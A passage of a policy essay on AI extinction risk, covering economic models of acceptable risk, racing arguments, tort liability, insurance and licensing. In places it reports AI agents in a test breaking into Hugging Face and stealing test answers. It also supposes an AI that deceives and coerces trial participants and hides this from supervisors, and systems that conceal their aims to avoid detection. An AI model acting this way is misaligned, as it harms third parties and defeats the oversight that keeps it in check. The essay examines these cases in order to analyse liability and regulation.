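AI might also make people much richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year it runs. He values a year of an average American's life at six times what that person consumes in a year. The expected loss of life from each year of AI is therefore worth 6% of consumption, less than the 10% gain, so AI is worth running. If the risk is 2% a year, the loss is 12%, and Jones's planner, who decides for everybody, switches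 AI off at once.

As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner eventually stops even at 1%. How soon depends on the coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. If the coefficient is 1, doubling someone's income benefits her equally however rich she already is. The planner then runs AI for 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the coefficient is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

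In this model, the poor should be more willing to gamble than the rich. With a coefficient of 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 times yearly consumption to someone who consumes half as much as the average American, and 13 times to someone who consumes twice the average. At a risk of 1% a year, the poorer person would want AI to run and the richer one would want it shut off immediately. AI executives are rich, so by this reasoning they should be among the most cautious people. In slides presenting these results, Jones (2025) wonders whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse".

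In a second model, Jones calculates what one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking. In the model's baseline, consumption grows by 2% and 1% of people die each year.

| What AI brings | Highest acceptable risk, coefficient about 1 | Coefficient 2 | Coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

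With a coefficient of 3, even unlimited wealth does not justify a 3% risk of extinction, but halving the death rate makes a 25% risk acceptable. Jones explains that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units". A person killed by AI loses the same thing as a person killed by cancer, and extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. The economic case for taking a large risk therefore depends mostly on medical advances.

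The model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, although Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds the possibility of a pause, and a correction in August 2025 showed that pausing is best under some assumptions.

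The benefits that make AI attractive also make safety worth a lot of money. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years and that spending could halve it. Under those assumptions, a society that cared nothing for future generations should spend 15.8% of its income on reducing the risk each year for the decade. When Jones varied the assumptions over 10 million simulations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of income. It was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. A developer who defends AI by citing its benefits for selfish people should therefore expect those people to want far more spent on safety.

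None of these models justifies leaving the decision to a developer. Jones's planner adds up everyone's welfare and has no financial stake in an AI company. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity. Great benefits are a good reason for a legitimate institution to allow some risk, and a developer that believes in them can try to persuade such an institution. But they do not give the developer the authority to decide, even where ex ante contractualism would approve of the gamble.

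### If a worse developer would win

A developer can concede all of this and reply that its refusal would protect nobody. Suppose a rival is certain to build superintelligence, with a 20% risk of extinction, unless a more careful lab gets there first with a system that carries a 10% risk. The lab would win with probability q. But its entry also intensifies the race and raises the risk of both systems by r percentage points. If it enters, the total risk in percentage points is

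q × (10 + r) + (1 − q) × (20 + r) = 20 − 10q + r.

If the lab stays out, the risk is 20%. Entry therefore makes the world safer only if r, the percentage points of risk it adds, is less than 10q, where q is the lab's chance of winning. A lab with a 50% chance of winning can add up to five points before it does more harm than good, while a lab with a 20% chance can add only two.

A lab can raise r by making its rivals hurry, attracting investors to the field or making discoveries that others copy. It can also lower r by publishing safety research that its rivals use. When r is negative, the lab helps even if it has no chance of winning.

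The result depends heavily on how careful the lab really is. Suppose the lab has an even chance of winning and its entry adds three percentage points of risk whoever wins. If its own system would carry a 10% risk, its entry lowers the total to 18%. But if the lab has overestimated its own care and the true figure is 18%, its entry raises the total to 22%.

There may also be some chance, s, that nobody builds if the lab stays out, perhaps because its refusal persuades governments to act. Entry then helps only if r is less than 10q − 20s. With q at 50% and r at 1, staying out is safer if s is above 20%. A commenter on *On extinction risk over time and AI* notes that many arguments for building stop at the claim that coordinating so that nobody builds is infeasible. The commenter thinks such coordination is worth working for because other causes are very unlikely to drive humanity extinct in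 the next few decades.

Every developer can use this defence by citing the others. Suppose five labs are equally careful, and each would create a 15% risk if it built alone. Each believes that its own system would carry a 10% risk and everyone else's 20%. Each lab that enters after the first adds one percentage point to the risk of every system. The second lab expects an even chance of winning, so it would enter even if that added up to 5 points. The fifth expects a one-in-five chance, so it would accept up to 2. All five enter in good conscience, and the risk rises from 15% to 19%. In the racing models described earlier, the same result can occur even if no lab overrates its own safety.

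Some developers fear a rival for reasons other than extinction, mainly that an authoritarian state would use AI to dominate the world. The calculation can include that danger only if people agree on how bad it is compared with extinction. They may not agree, and the developer's judgment has no more authority than anyone else's.

### What a lesser evil permits

Suppose entry does lower the total risk, with q at 50% and r at 1. The risk falls from 20% to 16%, which means 320 million fewer expected deaths. The benefit is enormous, even though the lab now has a 5.5% chance of being the one that kills everybody. Philosophers call this a lesser-evil justification, meaning that an act that would ordinarily wrong people becomes permissible because it prevents something much worse.

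A passenger who takes the wheel of a bus from a drunk driver may well have done the right thing, even if she has never driven a bus. But she has not acquired a right to drive the other passengers around. If she had that right, she wouldn't need the drunk driver as a reason. Her reason for driving ends as soon as somebody can stop the bus safely, and good fares don't entitle her to keep going.

A developer that relies on this defence is saying that it would prefer nobody to build the system but can't stop the others. It should therefore support measures that could stop them, including enforceable limits that also bind the developer itself. If it lobbies against workable limits, it helps preserve the danger it cites as its excuse. It should also keep checking whether its presence still lowers the risk, let outsiders check too, and leave the race if it no longer does. The defence doesn't justify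 taking more risk than the race requires, so a lab two years ahead of its rivals can't blame them for its decision to skip three months of testing.

This defence is also hard to reconcile with the first. If the benefits of AI made the gamble good for everyone, building AI wouldn't be an evil, and the developer would have no reason to want its rivals stopped.

### Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

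Carlsmith spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he wrote about the dangers of advanced AI. In November 2025 he left for Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models and write the document that describes that character. Speaking only for himself, he explained that he thinks no company should have the power to endanger everyone, but that joining one can be right.

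He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future. He also thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic will cause human extinction or disempowerment, or play an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this. He believes no developer has an adequate plan. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky, or to have weaker AI systems solve the safety problem under great commercial and political pressure.

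Carlsmith also rejects the first defence, because he does not believe AI's medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk. He thinks the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence rest on the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. Even these can be bad, he says, if the speaker merely wants to be "part of the action". He writes that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk", and thinks that ideally no single government would be either, though he is less sure this is feasible. He wants coordinated, enforceable restraint until developers understand far better how to build superintelligence safely.

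He still does not think that Anthropic should shut down on its own. Some of its rivals say they would continue whatever anyone else did, so he doubts that its example would persuade them to stop. He expects the good Anthropic does by studying dangerous behaviour in its models, sharing safety research and supporting regulation to outweigh whatever it adds to the race, though he is less certain of this than he would like. He also thinks that someone can be right to join an organisation that does more harm than good if her own work there does enough good. He says that Anthropic should perhaps drop out of the race at some point, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

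The two halves of this position are consistent. A doctor can believe that private prisons should not exist and still treat the prisoners in one. But the doctor does little to help the prison expand, whereas someone who makes Claude better behaved also makes it a better product, and its sales help pay for the next model. Carlsmith acknowledges the general problem that a new employee usually strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing.

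Several readers were unconvinced by Carlsmith's explanation. One argued that someone with influence over safety decisions should not stand to lose a fortune if a model turns out to be unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a conflict of interest, but planned to accept shares in Anthropic for the time being, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and his family's. An Anthropic employee said that owning shares made very little difference to their judgement. Another reader replied that people are often unaware of what influences them.

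Another critic pointed out that many Anthropic employees seemed to share Carlsmith's views, but that the views did not appear to guide the company's lobbying. If that is true, it is a more serious problem than the shares, because a lesser-evil defence mainly requires supporting limits on everyone. Carlsmith had not signed the Statement on Superintelligence. He said he supported the right kind of global prohibition and might still sign, but first wanted to work out how much public support a safe technology should need.

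A third reader asked what would make it right for Anthropic to leave the race, and quoted Holden Karnofsky, who also works there, on a similar question. Karnofsky, speaking for himself, had said he would want no part in building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade governments and other companies to act, and he could not draw a line in advance. This is a fair description of a hard decision, but if a company can't say which facts about its rivals would make it stop, outsiders can't tell whether it is racing reluctantly or would have raced anyway.

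## Liability: making developers pay for the risk

A developer that is racing only because a worse rival might win still has little financial reason to be as careful as the people it endangers would like. One way to give it a reason is to make it pay for the harm it does. In the United States this happens mainly through tort law, which lets people sue over civil wrongs other than broken contracts, such as car accidents and medical malpractice. One advantage of damages is that a court can make a developer pay for strangers' losses without persuading it to care more about them. However, nobody could sue after an extinction.

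### Negligence, defective products and dangerous activities

Most injury claims allege negligence, meaning the defendant failed to take reasonable care and caused the harm as a result. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor at Touro, explains why this would be hard to prove against an AI company. The victim would have to name a precaution that would have prevented the injury, but nobody knows how to make advanced systems reliably safe. The victim also couldn't argue that the company should never have built the system. If a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether he was speeding or texting, but they don't ask whether his trip was worth the danger or he needed such a heavy car.

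Product liability lets people sue the commercial seller of a defective product. If a manufacturing flaw makes a product differ from its design, the seller must pay for the harm this causes, even if the seller was careful. But a dangerous AI model is usually the model its maker meant to ship, so the victim would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which is almost as hard as proving negligence. A seller can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger, but warning customers does little to protect third parties.

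Under strict liability, whoever causes harm must pay for it, even if they took reasonable care. Courts apply it to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The legal test he quotes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* requires that the activity be uncommon and that it "create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved is careful. He thinks training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable abilities and uncontrollable goals meets this test. Judges could add it to the list without departing much from existing law, but he doubts they will do so for any kind of software unless somebody first convinces them of the danger.

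The case became easier to argue in the summer of 2026. During a test, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, counts at least four breaches. He argues that no safeguards will remove all the danger to digital infrastructure, just as none make dynamite completely safe, so developers should pay for the damage however careful they were. Juries would then not have to use cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care requires. He would let victims recover damages from either the company hosting a model or the customer using it.

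OpenAI was testing its agents, not selling them, so product liability would probably not cover the breach. Negligence might, since Porcaro says OpenAI ran the test with few safeguards. Strict liability is less certain than the comparison with dynamite suggests, because courts have traditionally reserved it for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, whereas the agents took answers to a test of hacking skills. Porcaro thinks judges could stretch the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack leads to physical harm, and that state legislatures could also extend it.

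Geistfeld (2026) objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect, because their cost of insuring against injury might rise by more than the extra safety is worth. This objection is serious for ordinary accidents but much weaker for a catastrophe that nobody can insure themselves against.

### The judgment-proof problem

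Even if courts held developers strictly liable, a company could lose no more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard account of how defendants behave when they are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it would cost only $30,000. Likewise, an electricity company worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely.

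In Shavell's model, society wants the level of care, x, that minimises

x + p(x) × L,

where p(x) is the chance of an accident and L the harm it does. A company that cares only about money and owns assets of y, which are less than L, minimises

x + p(x) × y.

Once L is larger than y, it disappears from the company's calculation. Doubling the harm changes nothing.

Shavell also found that this problem is worse under strict liability than under negligence. Suppose a company worth $1.75 trillion, like Anthropic after its first day of trading, could spend $10 billion on a precaution that cuts the chance of a survivable catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. If the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, the precaution saves society $50 billion in expectation. Under strict liability, it saves the company only 0.5% of $1.75 trillion, or $8.75 billion, which is less than the precaution costs, so the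 company doesn't take it. Under negligence, a company that takes the required precaution owes nothing if the catastrophe happens anyway, so it saves the whole 1% of $1.75 trillion, or $17.5 billion, and the precaution is worth its cost.

The advantage of negligence over strict liability depends on a court knowing which precaution to require. If nobody knows what would make a system safe, a careful company has no standard to comply with. Negligence also gives a company no reason to ask whether it should build the system at all.

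Most of the other remedies that Shavell discusses fail at this scale. Lawmakers could require companies to hold a minimum level of assets before doing something dangerous, but no company has $10,000 trillion, the cost of losing eight billion lives at the low value per life used earlier. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such requirements may shut out poorer parties whose activity is worthwhile. Courts could pursue shareholders or other defendants, but Weil estimates that sharing liability among several companies would raise the largest payable sum less than tenfold. The threat of prison might deter an executive who has little to fear from bankruptcy, but prison, like damages, requires a functioning court after the disaster.

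### Damages for near misses

Weil's answer is to charge for the catastrophe before it happens. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), which announced a talk he gave that February, lists this as one of three parts of his plan, with strict liability and compulsory insurance. It would work as follows:

1. An AI system does harm that its developer can afford to pay for, and the victims sue.
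2. The court awards them ordinary compensation.
3. The jury considers whether the same failure could have led to an uninsurable catastrophe, one so large that no defendant or insurer could pay for it.
4. If so, the jury estimates how likely that catastrophe was, using what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system.
5. The jury multiplies that probability by the size of the catastrophe and adds punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victims' own losses, to cover the result.

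Weil's example is an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. Weil supposes that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that catastrophe is $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, this would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

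That sum is right only if the developer could be sure that the fault would show itself in some payable way before it did anything worse. If there was only a one-in-ten chance of that, a developer deciding whether to deploy would expect to pay a tenth of $2 billion. To make it expect the full cost, the award has to be ten times as large. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, gave the general argument, which is that extra damages make up for the occasions on which an injurer escapes paying. So if p is the chance of catastrophe, L its cost and m the chance of a near miss, the award should be

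p × L / m.

The general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, also by Weil, gives this result when there is one possible near miss. It sets a plaintiff's share of the punitive damages at

N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

N is the expected uninsurable harm, or p × L. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total payable harm that the developer should have expected. If one plaintiff would suffer all of that harm and it had a chance m of happening, CP/CT equals 1/m. Weil's worked examples omit dividing by m, and he describes CT as the harm that the system has actually done. If CT is defined that way, the formula would set damages far too low whenever near misses are unlikely. The last fraction, EP/EA, is how closely this type of harm is tied to the catastrophe, divided by the average for all the payable harms.

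Suppose that the catastrophe would cost 10^16 dollars, or $10,000 trillion, and that the chance of a near miss is 1%.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | Award after a near miss | Share a $1.75 trillion company could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $100 million | $10 billion | All |
| 1 in 10 million | $1 billion | $100 billion | All |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 billion | $10 trillion | 17.5% |
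| 1 in 1,000 | $10 trillion | $1,000 trillion | 0.175% |
| 1 in 10 | $1,000 trillion | $100,000 trillion | 0.00175% |

When the risk is one in ten million, the remedy works as Weil intends. The developer has a 1% chance of paying $100 billion, so its expected payment equals the $1 billion of expected harm it imposes on everyone else. A developer willing to accept a 25% risk of extinction would expect to pay the same amount as one willing to accept almost none, so their different values would matter much less.

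If the chance of catastrophe is one in 100,000, the award is $10 trillion, more than any developer is worth. A company worth $1.75 trillion could pay the full award only if the chance were no higher than about one in 570,000. Above that, the judgment-proof problem returns. The company loses everything after a near miss whether the chance of catastrophe was one in 100,000 or one in ten, so it has no financial reason to reduce the danger from the higher figure to the lower one. The prospect of bankruptcy still has some deterrent effect and might persuade a cautious board not to deploy. But the figures that insiders give for AI as a whole are tens of thousands of times higher than the range in which the remedy works properly. The award could reflect the danger accurately only if each system accounted for a minute part of that total.

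### What the Constitution allows

American courts award punitive damages only when a defendant acted with malice or recklessness, which is much worse than carelessness. Weil thinks victims of AI could seldom prove recklessness. Developers' public statements might help them. An executive who has put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more can hardly say he never considered it, although he could reply that he was trying to lower the risk by building the technology before somebody worse did. Relying on such statements would also punish candour, since a company whose leaders never gave an estimate would be safer in court.

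Requiring malice or egregious conduct for punitive damages has little economic justification. A company can impose an enormous uninsurable risk without malice, and ordinary compensation will still deter it too little. Calandrillo (2012) argues that courts should award punitive damages even without egregious conduct if the defendant has escaped liability before. Judges have mostly not followed this advice, perhaps because many people see punitive damages as a way to condemn bad behaviour. Judges also could not easily drop the requirement for AI alone, and Weil expects any such change to come from a legislature.

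A state legislature can rewrite its tort law, but the Constitution's guarantee of due process still limits the size of punitive awards. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards much above nine times the victim's compensation would be acceptable. In the clinical trial, compensation comes to $10 million and punitive damages to $2 billion, a ratio of 200 to one. A punitive award of $100 billion would stay within nine to one only if the victims' losses exceeded $11 billion. In 2007 the Court added that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, though they may consider the danger to others when they judge how badly the company behaved. Weil's remedy comes close to what that ruling forbids, because nearly all the harm it charges for would fall on people outside the lawsuit.

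Weil has some precedent on his side. In 1993 the Court upheld a $10 million award in a case with only $19,000 of actual damage, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But those potential losses were the victim's own. Weil suggests that a statute announcing the rule in advance would give companies fair notice of what they might owe. It would do less to address the ratio of the award to the actual damage, which is a particular problem for AI because an informative near miss may do very little damage. The breach at Hugging Face was alarming for what it revealed about OpenAI's control of its agents, but the stolen answers were worth little.

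### Hidden warnings and no warnings

A developer facing large awards for near misses can avoid them by making its system safer, or by training away the small failures that bring lawsuits while leaving the larger danger in place. Weil concedes this problem, and his formula partly addresses it by making the award for each near miss larger when fewer are expected. If a developer with a one-in-ten-million chance of causing catastrophe cuts its chance of a near miss from 1% to 0.5%, the award doubles to $200 billion and its expected liability remains $1 billion. Training away near misses therefore saves the developer nothing unless it eliminates all of them.

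This protection fails once the award is more than the company can pay. At a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe, a company worth $1.75 trillion loses everything after a near miss in either case. Halving the chance of a near miss therefore cuts its expected loss from $17.5 billion to $8.75 billion, but leaves everyone else in as much danger as before, and possibly more, because they are half as likely to get a warning.

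The fraction EP/EA, which is based on what Weil calls an elasticity, is supposed to direct the penalty towards the failures that matter most. If precautions that halve one type of harm also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce that risk by only a tenth, it is 0.2. Suppose a system might either deceive its supervisors, with an elasticity of 1, or make clumsy errors, with an elasticity of 0.2, and the average is 0.6. Victims of the deception would receive five times as much per dollar of injury as victims of the errors. This is sensible in principle, but a jury would have to choose these numbers after hearing rival experts, in a field where experts disagree by factors of thousands.

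The remedy has no effect if a catastrophe would come without warning. A system capable enough to hide its aims until it could act on them might never cause a payable harm, and m would be close to zero. The award would then approach infinity in theory, but the developer would expect never to pay it. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, worried that this described the most capable systems. Weil answered that some systems would be short-sighted, or care so much about a narrow goal that they didn't mind being caught, and that others would try to seize power and fail. He also pointed out that companies need only expect near misses, so the threat of liability could deter them even if no near misses occurred. He accepts that his plan would deter too little if developers became confident that near misses wouldn't happen.

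The breaches in the summer of 2026 partly support his view, since several systems misbehaved in ways that people noticed and survived. But they are weak evidence about later systems, which may be better at avoiding detection.

### Insurance and its limits

Weil would also make developers buy liability insurance before they train or deploy a dangerous system, and the required cover would rise with the system's capabilities. A company that couldn't get affordable cover or raise enough capital from investors would have to wait. This would help with developers who honestly underestimate the danger. An executive who dismisses the risk of extinction won't worry about paying damages for it, but an insurer loses money if it believes him and he is wrong.

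Shavell showed that compulsory insurance leads to the right level of care if insurers can observe a company's precautions and set premiums accordingly. If they can't, insurance makes the company less careful, because it no longer stands to lose its own assets. In his example, an electricity company might skimp on training its operators if its insurer couldn't tell. AI insurers would have to judge AI training methods that even the developers don't fully understand.

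They would also need enough money. Weil put the largest available policies at about $10 billion in 2024, which would cover an award only in the top row of the table. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic's prospectus warned of a catastrophe causing losses that could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise. Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026), published the same month, reported instead that no single insurer might have the capacity. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed against five AI companies, cites the amended prospectus of 10 November for the stronger claim that the whole insurance industry might be unable to bear the risk.

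The difference matters because insurers often pool risks that are too large for any one of them. A pool could solve the problem if it were only that no single insurer could pay. For extinction, the plaintiffs' version is plainly true, whatever the filing's exact words. Insurance can also fall short for much smaller losses. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that Anthropic's policies did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

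### The nuclear model and the state as insurer

Nuclear power once posed a similar problem. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must carry insurance, and in return the law limits their liability. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes three layers of coverage today. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. The paper credits this scheme with giving insurers the confidence to enter the market, and recommends something comparable for AI catastrophes. It adds that a government offering such a guarantee can demand security and openness in exchange.

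Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, also draws on the nuclear precedent. He thinks that insurers with clear liabilities to cover will study the risks and press for safer designs, and that this will make it easier to write good regulations later. Weil rejects the model for AI. He argues that engineers know how to run a nuclear plant safely but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves. He thinks the Act makes sense as a way to compensate victims but not to prevent a catastrophe. The size of the layers supports his view, since at $1.25 million per life the first two would cover fewer than 11,000 deaths, and a developer would have no financial reason to prevent further deaths.

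Even without such a law, companies may expect the government to rescue them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls this "charity hazard" and says it requires a disaster large enough to force an emergency response and an industry the government considers too important to let fail. Frontier AI could meet both conditions. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the government seems to have given the companies responsible little for free, but they still relied on its emergency services and funds.

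In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the state openly act as the insurer and charge developers for it. Every developer training a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run. The nuclear programme based its fees on a plant's maximum power output, so operators could not lower them by running the plant more carefully. Trout wants fees that vary with the risk, so someone would have to estimate it.

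Trout would ask the experts, including the developers, and reward honest answers with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert estimates the risk and predicts what the others will say. An answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted. For example, if the group expected 15% of experts to choose one in 10,000 and 30% do, that answer scores well. An expert who believes most of the others are honest does best by being honest too. Since developers want low fees, Trout suggests ignoring a company's own estimate when setting its fee, fining collusion and making sure most respondents are independent. The fees would help pay for safety research.

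Charging in advance has a large advantage over waiting for a near miss, because the government doesn't have to increase the charge to account for the chance that no near miss occurs. At a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe, the fee would be $100 billion, while Weil's award would be $10 trillion. The developer would also have to pay even if there were never a near miss. Trout describes the scheme as a kind of Pigouvian tax, so it depends on a very precise estimate of the risk, like the corrective tax discussed earlier. Experts' guesses could still be wrong even if the truth serum reveals what they think.

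Against extinction, the fee would be useful for its effect on developers and for the safety research it paid for. It would not work as insurance, because Trout concedes in a footnote that governments could not pay the damages from an existential catastrophe either.

### Proposed laws in America and Europe

No federal statute in the United States makes AI developers strictly liable for catastrophic risk, and the proposals in Congress are still drafts. In October, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts had drafted the CLAIM Act to clarify when developers are liable for harm done by their agents and to make it easier for third parties to sue. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models'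 unintended actions against third parties. That clause fits the Hugging Face breach well, because the victim wasn't a customer and OpenAI didn't intend the attack. But liability for what a model has done doesn't by itself make the developer pay for the catastrophe the model might have caused.

A new federal law could also do damage if judges read it as replacing state tort law. Weil wants any regulatory statute to expressly preserve people's right to sue.

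In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence from AI companies and to establish that a company's fault caused their injury. In 2025 the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement and withdrew the proposal. The European Union's revised product-liability rules cover software, but they apply to products that a company has put on the market or into service, so it is unclear whether they cover harm done during internal testing.

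The American breaches have revived the argument. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members of the European Parliament, including Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, now see gaps in the law. They argue that it doesn't fully protect people or European businesses when large companies' experiments go wrong. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. The Act lets officials demand information from companies and fine them, but a fine paid to the authorities does not compensate a business whose systems an agent has damaged.

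### Whether tort law can do more than fill gaps

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare in 2024 that tort law should mostly be a "gap-filler" until governments regulate frontier AI properly. According to Weil, they doubt that tort law can handle very large harms and worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. They also think that courts may develop the law too slowly and that the threat of damages may not deter irrational developers.

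Weil replies that strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. A legislature could announce the rules before the first case, so nobody would have to wait for the courts, and insurers could restrain developers who ignore the danger. His best argument is that strict liability gives companies a reason to look for better safety practices, because they must pay for their failures however careful they have been. A regulator can order companies to follow known practices, and negligence law can punish them for failing to, but neither gives them much reason to improve on those practices. A jury also learns from seeing how a system failed, while a regulator has to estimate the risk beforehand.

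This is persuasive for harms that a company can pay for, and for catastrophes that are both very unlikely and likely to be preceded by a warning. Cyberattacks by runaway agents are a good example, because investigators can often trace the damage to a particular system. But van der Merwe and his colleagues are closer to the truth about extinction if the odds are anything like those some developers give, because the threat of damages stops growing long before the risk reaches 10%. Weil accepts that liability has limits, and told Filan that no policy short of a ban would save people from a company that deployed a deadly system which everyone had good reason to think safe.

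Some harms also have no suitable defendant. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases something dangerous. Weil thinks no court would hold Meta responsible, although making rivals hurry is one of the main ways a developer can add to the danger. Courts in one country may be unable to enforce their judgments in another, and private lawsuits become much less useful if governments take over the leading projects.

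Liability also leaves the decision with the developer. In Weil's clinical trial, 100 participants would share $2 billion in punitive damages for a danger that also threatened many other people. Those others would receive nothing and would have had no say in whether to accept the danger. A developer that could afford such awards could keep deploying systems that they would have refused.

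## Regulation, court orders and international duties

Regulation, unlike liability, applies before a harm occurs. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, who later described the judgment-proof problem, gave four tests for choosing between the two. Liability does better if companies know more than officials about the risks they run, or if lawsuits cost less than inspections. Regulation does better if companies couldn't pay for the harm they might do, or if they would often avoid being sued for it.

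### Applying the four tests to extinction

The best reason to leave precautions to developers is that their engineers know how they trained a model and how it behaved in testing, while officials see mostly what the company reports. Shavell reasoned that a well-informed company that must pay for its mistakes will find better and cheaper precautions than an agency would. But even with this knowledge, developers' staff are guessing at how likely a model is to kill everyone. An agency that could demand reports from every developer would also notice things that no single company can, such as the same failure in five laboratories.

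Ability to pay is a strong argument for regulation, because a developer could cover only a tiny part of the loss from an extinction. Nobody would be left to sue it, either. Shavell had in mind companies that escape lawsuits because the harm appears years later, is spread thinly over many people, or cannot be traced to one company. All of these problems could apply to an AI disaster that people survived, especially if several developers' systems had contributed to it.

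Liability costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only when something goes wrong, whereas inspectors must be paid every year. This is a good reason not to license low-risk businesses such as bakeries, but it hardly matters for extinction. If the loss is $10,000 trillion, a regulator that costs $10 billion a year pays for itself by lowering the annual probability of extinction by one in a million.

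The answers are different for a smaller accident like the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and the victim was a company with lawyers. Shavell thought that liability and regulation often work best together, with courts covering what inspectors miss. He also thought that obeying the rules should not automatically excuse a company from paying damages.

### What a licence changes

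Under licensing, a developer may not build or release a system until a public body approves it, so the developer no longer decides how much risk is acceptable. In the earlier example, five developers all knew that the risk was 5%, and the two with thresholds of 10% and 25% went ahead. If a licensing body accepts at most 0.1%, neither of them can go ahead, and nor could a sixth developer with an even higher threshold. Nobody has to show that these developers' values are mistaken, and they can still argue for a higher limit, as anyone else can.

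The limit has to apply to the total risk from all systems as well as to the risk from each one. If the body licensed 35 systems, each with an independent 0.1% risk of causing extinction, the total risk of extinction would be 3.4%. A body that receives every application can enforce a limit on the industry's total risk, which no single developer can do.

A licence also determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the evidence leaves a 40% chance that a system carries a 10% risk of extinction and a 60% chance that it carries none, so the overall risk is 4%. If an agency had to prove that the system was more likely than not to be dangerous, it would fail, and the developer could go ahead. If the developer instead had to prove that the risk was below 0.1%, the developer would fail and could not go ahead.

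Whether a company must wait for a regulator's approval or may proceed unless the regulator objects can matter a great deal. From 1938 an American company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration didn't object within a set period, usually 60 days. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the medical officer Frances Kelsey kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. Thalidomide was later found to cause severe birth defects, and in 1962 Congress changed the law so that companies had to wait for approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds the older kind of rule in one proposed framework for AI. A government centre would have to evaluate each model before release, but it couldn't block the model, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed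 its deadline. The strength of this check would depend on how many qualified staff the centre had.

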